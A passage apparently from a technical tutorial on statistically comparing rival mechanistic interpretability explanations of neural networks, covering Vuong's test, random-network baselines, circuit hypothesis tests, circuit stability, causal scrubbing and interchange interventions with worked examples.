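Training is also random, because the initial parameters are random and the data usually comes in random order. Results from a thousand prompts on one network support a claim about that network, but they count as only one observation for a claim about networks trained in the same way. To support the broader claim, the researcher needs to train more networks from different seeds.

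### From an algorithm to a forecast

An interchange intervention replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another prompt. An algorithm and a mapping together predict an answer for every such intervention. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, uses these predicted answers as labels and searches the activations for the subspace where swapping values best reproduces them, as measured by cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the label).

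Adding an error rate *e*, as before, turns this prediction into a forecast. With *K* possible answers, each of the wrong ones gets a probability of *e*/(*K* − 1). In the cup experiment with three owners, an error rate of 10 percent gives these forecasts for a patch on which the hypotheses disagree:

| Answer | Position forecast | Word forecast | Log-score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.90 | 0.05 | ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 |
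| Cy | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.89 |
| Bob | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the network's answer. If a patch misses the relevant activations, the answer remains "Bob" and the result favors neither hypothesis.

The researcher should estimate *e* on separate prompts. Estimating this one error rate on the test prompts would do little harm, but fitting the mapping on them could do more, because it can have thousands of adjustable numbers. If a subspace is tuned until patches give the answers the position hypothesis predicts, that hypothesis will look better than it should on the same prompts. Each rival therefore needs its own mapping, fitted with equal effort and scored on prompts that were not used to fit either one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) separates its data this way, extracting circuits from 1,000 prompts and measuring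 accuracy on 200 others.

### When there is a single best explanation

*Dead Salmons* treats interpretability as a statistical estimation problem, which the researcher defines by making three choices:

- **The query distribution, μ.** As before, this is the weighted set of questions that an explanation must answer.
- **The class of explanations.** This could be all circuits below a certain size, or a short list of algorithms.
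- **The error measure, D.** This measures how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error,

risk(*h*) = E*_q_*[D(network's answer to *q*, answer of *h* to *q*)],

where the average is over queries *q* drawn from μ. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation in the class has the lowest risk.

Vuong's test fits into this framework when the class contains only the position and word forecasts and D is the negative log score. The difference between the two forecasts' risks is then their average log-score difference, and Vuong's null hypothesis is that the risks are equal.

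Whether the best explanation is unique depends on all three choices as well as on the network. Adding patched prompts to μ can break the tie between the cup hypotheses, but enlarging the class can create new ties. If a network has two parallel pathways that can each produce the behavior alone, a circuit containing only one can be as faithful as a circuit containing only the other. Méloux and colleagues also write that a broad query distribution can separate more explanations, but that estimating the risk then takes more interventions.

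### Tests against randomly initialized networks

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Interpretability methods can also find structure where there is none to find, so Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If the real network's score is *T* and there are *B* random copies, the p-value is

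*p* = (1 + number of copies scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

One set of experiments applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, and compared each network with 20 random copies. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers were significantly better. Probes for the coordinates of places, in a small model called Pythia-160m, clearly beat the random baseline by the final layers. The random copies in that experiment kept the trained word embeddings, which already contained some geographic information.

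With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5 percent level only if it beats every copy. Twenty copies are therefore too few to correct for testing several layers. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 239 copies for BERT's 12 layers.

The random-network test is useful for screening hypotheses, but it isn't enough to choose between rivals, because the position and word hypotheses might both fit the trained network far better than they fit random ones.

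### Tests of one circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already brought formal tests to circuits. (This is Claudia Shi, not the Shi who corrected Vuong's test.) They devised five:

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points | Does not reject |
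| Independence | The model's score is unrelated to the score of what remains after removing the circuit | Does not reject |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added edge, over 90 percent of the time | Does not reject for any edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 percent of the time | Rejects |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 percent of the time | Rejects |

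The first three tests describe an ideal circuit, while the last two only check whether the circuit is better than a random selection of edges (connections between two components).

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that compiles written code into a transformer, so their correct circuits were known. One of these reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of *x* tokens. The remaining four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

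- Induction continues repeated text, in a two-layer model.
- Docstring predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, in a four-layer model.
- Indirect object identification (IOI) completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", in GPT-2 small.
- Greater-Than completes a range of years with a later year, also in GPT-2 small.

The Tracr circuits passed all three ideal tests: equivalence, independence and minimality. Every circuit from a trained model failed equivalence. The IOI circuit outscored its model on 24 percent of prompts, and the others did so on 10 percent or less. The Induction circuit passed independence and minimality, but the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed both. The paper reports conflicting minimality results for the Docstring circuit, which passes in the main results but fails in the appendix, where fewer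 than half of its edges are significant.

All four trained circuits did better than chance on the easier tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was still true for every circuit except Docstring.

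A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test fails to find a problem, so a weak test is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems, so these passes need cautious interpretation. The damage results for IOI and Greater-Than also need care. Removing the circuit oddly scored as more damaging than removing the whole model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros.

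The answer can also depend on the choice of reference. *Interpretability As A Science* compares this to asking whether apples have a lot of vitamin C, which may be true compared with all foods and false compared with other fruits. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) uses a different reference, testing whether an attention head in an image model responds equally to animals and to other things.

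None of these comparisons is with a specific rival explanation. If the position and word hypotheses involve the same heads and connections, they correspond to the same circuit, and all five tests must give them the same result. If they involve different circuits, both could be better than nearly every random circuit.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Before comparing two explanations, researchers have to locate them in the network, and this step has its own sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this error for a popular family of methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. They resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each new dataset.

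The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their edges. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap much further. In one Llama model, a circuit for Greater-Than had an index of only 0.09 with the median circuit.

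Part of the problem is that an edge's true effect differs between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. They tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average index over 100 resamples is at least 0.8.

Instability can have several causes, and better methods remove some of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a scoring method that gave equally or more stable circuits when they resampled prompts. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits found in an image model with 40 random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97. But when two circuits are equally good, a stable method can still pick the same one every time.

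Changes in wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found the circuit for each prompt separately in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found more stability under paraphrase, with an average index of 0.80, but they did not paraphrase the verb task, and they averaged over many prompts to find each circuit. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an intermediate result. When a question about a model's confidence was reworded in three ways, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same.

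Two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but each worked on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the same methods detected a difference.

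*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports something similar for steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. Circuits from two samples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly the same.

How researchers run a circuit can also hide differences between rivals. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Two rivals that share components but differ in their connections would look more alike than they are.

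### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher has fitted both cup hypotheses on separate data, with a shared error rate of 10 percent, and tests them on 1,000 patched prompts. In 900 of these, the two prompts in the pair list the cups in the same order, so both hypotheses predict the same owner and get the same score. In the other 100, the order differs, and the network gives the position hypothesis's answer 57 times and the word hypothesis's answer 43 times.

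The position hypothesis gains 2.89 on 57 prompts and loses 2.89 on 43. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the difference is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Vuong's statistic is

*z* = √1000 × 0.04/0.9 = 1.4,

which is too small to choose between them.

The researcher could have seen this coming. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5 percent level, the number of independent prompts must be about

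*n* = (2.8 × 0.9/0.04)² ≈ 3,970,

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. A study that reports no difference should also say how large a difference it could have missed. Makou and colleagues do this for their transfer test, which had 80 percent power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model.

Simulation is an alternative when the formula is hard to trust. The researcher generates answers from each hypothesis and counts how often the comparison picks the hypothesis that generated them. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), a study of language learning, did this for three candidate mechanisms with 36 observations. Guessing would pick the true mechanism a third of the time. Likelihood picked it 82, 49 and 92 percent of the time, depending on which mechanism had generated the data.

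### Prompts from the same template

Researchers often generate prompts by filling names and objects into a few templates. Wu and colleagues' findings give reason to expect similar results from prompts that share a template, so such prompts are not independent.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates, with 25 prompts each, and score differences within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so *z* falls from 1.4 to 1.4/√5.8 ≈ 0.6. The average is only as precise as one from about 172 independent prompts.

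Writing more prompts from the same 40 templates barely helps, because with this correlation they can never provide more information than 40/0.2 = 200 independent prompts. With 25 prompts per template, 80 percent power would take about 920 templates. A simple way to get a valid *z* is to average the score differences within each template and run the paired test on the 40 averages. The averages are also worth inspecting because the network might use position in some templates and the word in others.

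### Choosing prompts that separate the rivals

The two hypotheses make the same prediction on nine-tenths of the prompts in the example, so those prompts don't help to choose between them. If the researcher instead draws 1,000 independent prompts from the tenth where the predictions differ, and the results again split 57 to 43, *z* rises to about 4.5.

But the average difference is now 0.4, and it describes only prompts where the order differs. If the hypotheses score the same on all other prompts, the researcher can multiply by one-tenth to recover the original average of 0.04, and the conclusion also holds for the full set. It might not hold if their scores differ elsewhere. For example, if the position hypothesis scores 0.05 lower on the other nine-tenths, the overall average difference is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005, so the word hypothesis is slightly better on the full set.

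Statisticians have studied how to choose informative experiments since at least the 1970s. Atkinson and Fedorov's T-optimal design method assumes one model is true and selects an experiment in which even the best-fitting version of its rival predicts badly. According to *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014), the resulting design roughly maximizes the power of a test between the two models. The method also works for non-nested models, but *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) reports that the designs are hard to find except in very simple cases.

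*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that chooses interventions one at a time. It starts with every candidate explanation that fits the ordinary data, runs an intervention for which some of their predictions differ, and discards those whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a set cost. In a test on image classifiers that might rely on either a digit's shape or the color of its ink, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. One wrong prediction eliminates a candidate, so the basic version suits exact predictions better than noisy ones like the cup forecasts.

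If the true mechanism is among the candidates, the survivors are guaranteed to match it on all of those interventions. Otherwise the guarantee can fail without warning. In the cup example, even a *z* of 4.5 would only show that the position hypothesis is closer to the truth than the word hypothesis. With an error rate of 10 percent, the position hypothesis should have been right on about 90 of the 100 prompts that separate the two, but it was right on 57. Cox's test on those 100 prompts rejects the position hypothesis by about 15 standard errors and the word hypothesis by about 21. The network may mix the two mechanisms or use a third. The researcher could keep the position hypothesis by allowing it a 43 percent error rate whenever the order differs, but then it would explain very little.

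Khanzadeh and colleagues suggest running a few extra interventions at random to check for a missing candidate explanation. They tried this on networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on, where guarantees covering that unit could be void. Twenty random interventions exposed 69 percent of the void guarantees.

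## Causal scrubbing as a comparison of hypotheses

In the cup experiment, the researcher swaps in a cue that should change the answer. A mechanistic hypothesis also implies that many other swaps won't change it. For example, if some activations carry only the position of a clause, replacing them with activations from any other prompt where the position is the same should have no effect on the answer.

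*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes a method that simultaneously makes all the swaps a hypothesis permits and measures how much of the network's performance survives.

### How the method works

A hypothesis has three parts:

- **The network as a graph.** Each node is a computation, and arrows show which results feed into which computations. The researcher can rewrite the graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
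- **An interpretation graph.** This is usually much smaller, and its nodes compute things that people can understand, such as "the position of the clause with the blue cup".
- **A correspondence.** This pairs each interpretation node with a different network node. Two interpretation nodes joined by an arrow must correspond to network nodes that are also joined by one. Network nodes with no partner are unimportant under the hypothesis.

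The method tests the claim that if an interpretation node has the same value on two inputs, the activations of the corresponding part of the network should be interchangeable between those inputs. This claim is weaker than those of the mappings described earlier because the correspondence doesn't specify which activations stand for which values.

The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. The final output will be scored against the correct answer for this input.
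2. Look at the nodes that feed into the output. For each one that has a partner in the interpretation, draw a donor, meaning another input on which the partner has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Treat the donor as the new reference and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed into this one. Continue until you reach the network's inputs.
4. Wherever unimportant nodes feed into an important one, draw a single donor completely at random and use their activations on it.
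5. Compute the output from all these swapped activations and record the loss.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference inputs. A single run can combine many donors, up to 51 in one of Redwood's experiments. If a node feeds into several others, the algorithm computes it separately for each path to the output, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

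Redwood prefers swapping in activations from other inputs to setting activations to zero or to their average. A swapped activation still varies in the usual way, but it no longer carries information about the current input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network that normally relies on module M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to its average of zero triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. Swapping in M2's activations from other inputs damages the output, which shows that the network uses M2.

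To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Redwood compares it with the loss when each of the network's outputs is paired with the correct answer to a random input:

loss recovered = (*L*_shuffled_ − *L*_scrubbed_) / (*L*_shuffled_ − *L*_original_).

The score is 100 percent if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0 percent for the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters. It can also be negative or exceed 100 percent, so it isn't a true fraction.

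### A three-node example

The two cup hypotheses can use the same graph with three nodes. *L* holds the list of owners and colors, *C* holds the cue, and *D* combines them into an answer. Under the position hypothesis, *C* stands for the position of the right clause. Under the word hypothesis, it stands for the color in the question. The dataset has four prompts:

| Prompt | Clauses | Question | Position | Word | Answer |
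|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann red, Bob blue | Blue? | Second | Blue | Bob |
| 2 | Ann red, Bob blue | Red? | First | Red | Ann |
| 3 | Ann blue, Bob red | Blue? | First | Blue | Ann |
| 4 | Ann blue, Bob red | Red? | Second | Red | Bob |

Suppose the network uses position and never makes a mistake. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the original loss is 0. Half the correct answers are "Ann" and half are "Bob", so shuffling them gives a loss of 0.5.

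Under the position hypothesis, with prompt 1 as the reference, the donor for *L* must have the same clauses, so it can be prompt 1 or 2. The donor for *C* must have the position "second", so it can be prompt 1 or 4. If we draw prompt 2 for *L* and prompt 4 for *C*, then *D* receives the clauses "Ann red, Bob blue" and the cue "second", and outputs "Bob". This is the correct answer for prompt 1, even though we never ran the network on prompt 1. The other draws also give "Bob", and the same reasoning works for every reference prompt, so the scrubbed loss is 0 and the position hypothesis recovers 100 percent.

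Under the word hypothesis, the donor for *C* must contain the word "blue", so it can be prompt 1 or 3. Prompt 1 supplies the cue "second", so the answer is still "Bob". But in prompt 3 the blue cup is in the first clause, so the cue is "first" and the network answers "Ann". Half the draws give the wrong answer, so the scrubbed loss is 0.5 and the word hypothesis recovers 0 percent.

The result depends on having both clause orders in the dataset. With only prompts 1 and 2, the red cup always comes first, so position and color change together. Both hypotheses then permit the same swaps and score 100 percent. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation and warns that even if two features are highly but not perfectly correlated, a hypothesis based on the wrong one may have only a slightly lower score.

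### The parentheses study

Redwood first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and its nesting depth never falls below zero. In Redwood's hypothesis, two attention heads check whether the numbers are equal, and a third checks the depth.

The claim about the counting heads had two versions. In the first, the heads check only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. In the second, they also check whether it starts with an opening parenthesis. The versions are non-nested because each permits swaps that the other forbids. For example, the first version allows the heads' activations on ")(()" to be swapped with those on a balanced string, while the second instead allows swaps with strings that have unequal numbers.

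On 2,000 scrubbed inputs, the equal-numbers version had a loss of 0.52 (standard error 0.04) and a score of 88 percent. The version with both checks had a loss of 0.30 (standard error 0.03) and a score of 93 percent. The losses differ by more than four standard errors if the two samples were independent. From the 88 percent score alone, a reader could not have told that the hypothesis named the wrong check.

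Redwood then made the better version more specific:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Which checks the three heads carry out | 93% |
| The same, plus where the counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the first, plus how the depth head uses each position | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The scrubbed network's score of 72 percent corresponds to a loss of 1.22. This is worse than the loss of 0.57 for a model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 percent, the share of strings that are balanced. The scrubbed network scores well only because the zero point of the scale is a loss of 4.30, the original network's loss when the correct answers are shuffled. That loss is high because the network is very confident in its predictions.

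One of the inventors of causal scrubbing later commented on Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. At the actual scores, the inventor thought the explanations could be anything from good enough to basically useless for making advanced AI safe.

### The induction study

The second study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examined how a two-layer model continues repeated text. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can read, attends where they match, and copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys come from an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

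The researchers used web text that ended in tokens for which induction is often helpful. Feeding the induction heads a different text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores are shares of this gap of 0.053, so they aren't comparable with those from the parentheses study. The researchers tested six hypotheses in turn:

| What the induction heads use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
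| All first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 91% |
| The third hypothesis, with three of those heads treated as if they always attended to the current token when forming queries | 86% |
| The fifth hypothesis, with different attention for the one-token-back head at some unusual tokens | 89% |

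The parts of the standard account did better when scrubbed separately. The claim about values recovered 90 percent, the claim about keys 79 percent and the claim about queries 51 percent. Scrubbing them all together revealed much more of what the account was missing.

The researchers were happy with the score of 91 percent but thought the hypothesis was too vague about what the four heads did. They then looked for a more specific one that scored almost as well.

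### Comparing two hypotheses fairly

A researcher comparing two non-nested hypotheses should score both on the same reference inputs. The induction study also paired each text with a single other text, which supplied the replacement activations in every experiment. This pairing reduces chance variation in the comparison. When the hypotheses permit different replacement inputs, the researcher can still use the same one wherever both allow it.

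The comparison should use the difference in scrubbed loss on each reference input, averaged over several draws of donors. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 2 under each hypothesis and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference is then 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.8. With separate inputs for each hypothesis, it would be 8, and the researcher would need ten times as many inputs for the same precision. The paired standard errors described earlier also apply here.

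Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the difference looks convincing, which makes an ordinary confidence interval less reliable than its stated level. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. Even with a single check at the end, estimating the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 trials if the guarantee assumes nothing about the variance. A difference between two such scores can range from −1 to 1, so it takes about 2,950. In Asiaee's experiments, intervals that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than simpler ones that also allowed repeated checking. These methods require bounded scores, so a researcher would have to cap the log loss first.

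A precise comparison can still be unfair if one hypothesis is vaguer. A vague hypothesis permits fewer swaps, so there are fewer ways for it to fail. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps and always recovers 100 percent of the loss. A hypothesis with a single node, "the network finds the owner", also recovers 100 percent, because it lets us swap final outputs only between prompts with the same correct answer, which leaves the average loss unchanged.

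There is no agreed way to adjust for this. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the algorithm draws its inputs from the most random distribution the hypothesis allows, as measured by entropy. One of Redwood's tentative ideas was to limit how much each hypothesis could reduce this entropy. In the cup example, the position and word hypotheses each leave two equally likely donors for the cue, or one bit of entropy. They are equally specific in this sense, so we can compare their scores directly.

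When two hypotheses differ in specificity, the one that permits more swaps is clearly better if it also scores higher. Otherwise the researcher has to decide whether the extra detail justifies a score a few points lower, as in the choice between 91 and 86 percent in the induction study.

Even a higher score for a more specific hypothesis can be misleading. In one version of the parentheses hypothesis, the depth head read a single signal at each position, and the score was 77 percent. Splitting that signal into four parts with separate donors raised the score to 84 percent. A misleading signal from one donor could flip the network's answer, but mixing parts from four donors diluted that signal. Redwood did not consider the improvement legitimate, because the more specific hypothesis also permitted taking all four parts from one donor, which would bring the score back to 77 percent.

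### Joining a second hypothesis

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add a second hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both original hypotheses do. If the first hypothesis already includes everything that matters, the extra restrictions should barely change the score. A large change in either direction means that the first hypothesis left something out. This resembles the J test, which checks whether a rival's predictions add anything to a model.

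Suppose the cup network uses both cues. When they conflict, it follows position 70 percent of the time and the word 30 percent of the time. Half the swaps that the position hypothesis permits create a conflict, and 30 percent of those give a wrong answer, so the scrubbed loss is 0.15.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.15 | 70% |
| Word | 0.35 | 30% |
| Joined | 0 | 100% |

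The position hypothesis scores higher in the direct comparison, but the rise from 70 to 100 percent shows that it is incomplete. But with only four prompts, the joined hypothesis permits no swaps of the cue, so its perfect score is not evidence for or against it. To test it, the researcher needs more prompts with the same position and color but different names.

Joining can also expose a false hypothesis that scores too well. In an example from Redwood's appendix, a model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number because it cannot compute the bit.

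| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns an average of 0.25 points if the modes are equally common. One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct bit in hard mode. For a hard reference input, half the donors are easy inputs on which the model guessed the bit that is correct for the reference input. Scrubbing replaces "I don't know" with the correct answer in those cases, so the average for hard inputs rises from 0 to 5. The average for easy inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half their donors are hard inputs on which the model doesn't answer. The scrubbed model therefore earns an average of 2.625 points, more than ten times as many as the real one.

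An adversary can add the hypothesis that the mode matters. Donors must then come from the same mode, and the average drops back to 0.25. The large change shows that the original hypothesis left out something important.

This only works if someone finds the right addition. Redwood also did not know how to combine hypotheses that rewrite the network in incompatible ways. That is a serious gap, since rival explanations may well divide the same computation differently.

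### Tests on graphs with known answers

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small artificial graphs, where the right explanation is known. One graph added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, using 10,000 resampled inputs for each. The correct order had a scrubbed squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits also gave an error of 0, because it doesn't change any of the partial sums. For the other orders, the error grew with the number of partial sums they got wrong.

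The method failed when the graph itself made mistakes. In one example the task was to add up a list whose last number was either −1 or 1, but the graph always gave an answer that was too high by 2. The hypothesis was that the last number is irrelevant, which is false because the graph includes it in the sum. Scrubbing replaces the last number at random:

| Change to the last number | Share of trials | Error after scrubbing |
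|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| From 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
| From −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100 percent of the loss. Scrubbing changed half the answers, but the improvements and the damage canceled out. Shuffled answers gave an error of 6, so the graph performed better than chance.

Looking at the loss on each input would reveal the problem. Some readers suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones, which would also reveal it. Redwood researchers replied that a hypothesis would then have to explain random interference in the network, even interference that had no effect on average performance. They also pointed out that a hypothesis can match the outputs while omitting parts of the network. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), a hypothesis with one sine term gets every output right but misses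 two of the three components.

Another suggestion was to judge a hypothesis by the worst set of swaps it permits instead of by random ones. In the example above, the worst choice is to set the last number to 1 every time, which raises the average error to 3. Joining another hypothesis would not help here, because changes from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1 would remain equally common and cancel out.

*Practical Pitfalls* reports another kind of false acceptance, in which scrubbing cannot distinguish between algorithms that always give the same output, such as the sorting algorithms quicksort and mergesort. A Redwood researcher replied that this depends on how much detail the hypothesis includes. If a single node stands for "sort the list", the test cannot show how the network sorts it. If the hypothesis instead assigns the steps of quicksort to different parts of a network that actually uses mergesort,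 scrubbing those steps should damage the output. The researchers behind the synthetic tests agreed.

For a choice between rivals, this means writing out both algorithms down to the steps where they differ, because both will get the same score if those steps are hidden inside one node. Even then, a good score doesn't prove a hypothesis. The same Redwood researcher suggested thinking of the scrubbed loss as a prediction made from the hypothesis, and noted that false hypotheses can lead to true predictions.

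### When testing methods disagree

The choice of test can also determine which hypotheses survive. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Interchange interventions can also make swaps that should change it, and compare the network's answer with the candidate algorithm's. A third method, local consistency, translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and checks one step at a time. Each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects:

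| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node simply passes the whole input along | Accepts | Reject | Rejects |
| The algorithm includes an invented step that never affects its answer | Accepts | Accept | Rejects |
| The network averages two copies of a circuit, and the hypothesis includes only one | Rejects | Reject | Often accepts |

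An example for the last row is a network that averages the outputs of two heads, each of which computes the position of the right clause. The hypothesis includes only one head, so scrubbing replaces the other's activations with those from a random prompt, which can change the answer. A local test on ordinary runs still passes. The first head's output follows from its input as predicted, and the final answer follows from that output because the second head always computes the same position.

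The hypothesis is right about what the first head does, so it should pass if that is all the researcher is claiming, but it should fail if it is meant to describe everything that produces the answer. The disagreements may matter less for realistic hypotheses than for constructed ones like these. A commenter on Redwood Research's post, who had compared scrubbing with interchange interventions in detail, was unsure how severe or common the disagreements would be.

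### Use since 2022

One of the inventors later wrote, in a review posted under the original article, that there had been little follow-up. The inventor suggested that the method was annoying to implement, that it made explanations look bad, and that most interpretability researchers weren't very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful. The poor scores also contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that researchers had used scrubbing with some success on very small models.

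Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit causally, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains how to apply it to networks used in biostatistics. Its most lasting influence may be on how researchers remove components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making it common to replace a component's activations with those from other inputs, as an alternative to using averages.

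Passing the full test remains difficult, even for networks designed to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) drew heavily on causal scrubbing to check its circuits, but the circuits were not fully faithful by that standard. In early results, even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaced activations with their averages. The researchers used the averaging test instead and argued that the loss of faithfulness was "not so bad".

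## Comparing candidate algorithms by interchange interventions

Interchange interventions, unlike causal scrubbing, include swaps that should change a network's answer, such as the patched cue in the cup experiment. Researchers can run thousands of these interventions for each candidate algorithm and compare the scores, but the scores also depend on where in the network researchers look for each algorithm's variables.

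### How the score works

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable. Then run the algorithm on the base with the variable fixed at that value.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations that should hold the variable. Then run the network on the base with those activations swapped in.
3. Check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

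Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs on which the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's. An IIA of 100 percent means the algorithm predicted the result of every swap tested.

### Learning where a variable sits

Step 2 requires a guess about which activations hold the variable. Early studies swapped whole neurons, but a network can spread one variable over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a subspace instead. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps the first *k* of them, rotates back and lets the network continue. If *k* is 1, the swap happens along a single direction **v** of length 1:

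patched = base + (**v**·source − **v**·base) **v**.

DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network's parameters stay fixed. The training labels are the answers that the candidate algorithm predicts after each swap, so each candidate gets its own rotation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS located variables better than the other methods they compared.

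A perfect score on interchange interventions can still be consistent with two descriptions of what a subspace encodes. In *Finding Alignments*, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But the subspace could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the words. The words determine the relation, so swapping in both words from another input also swaps in their relation.

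### Four algorithms for one price check

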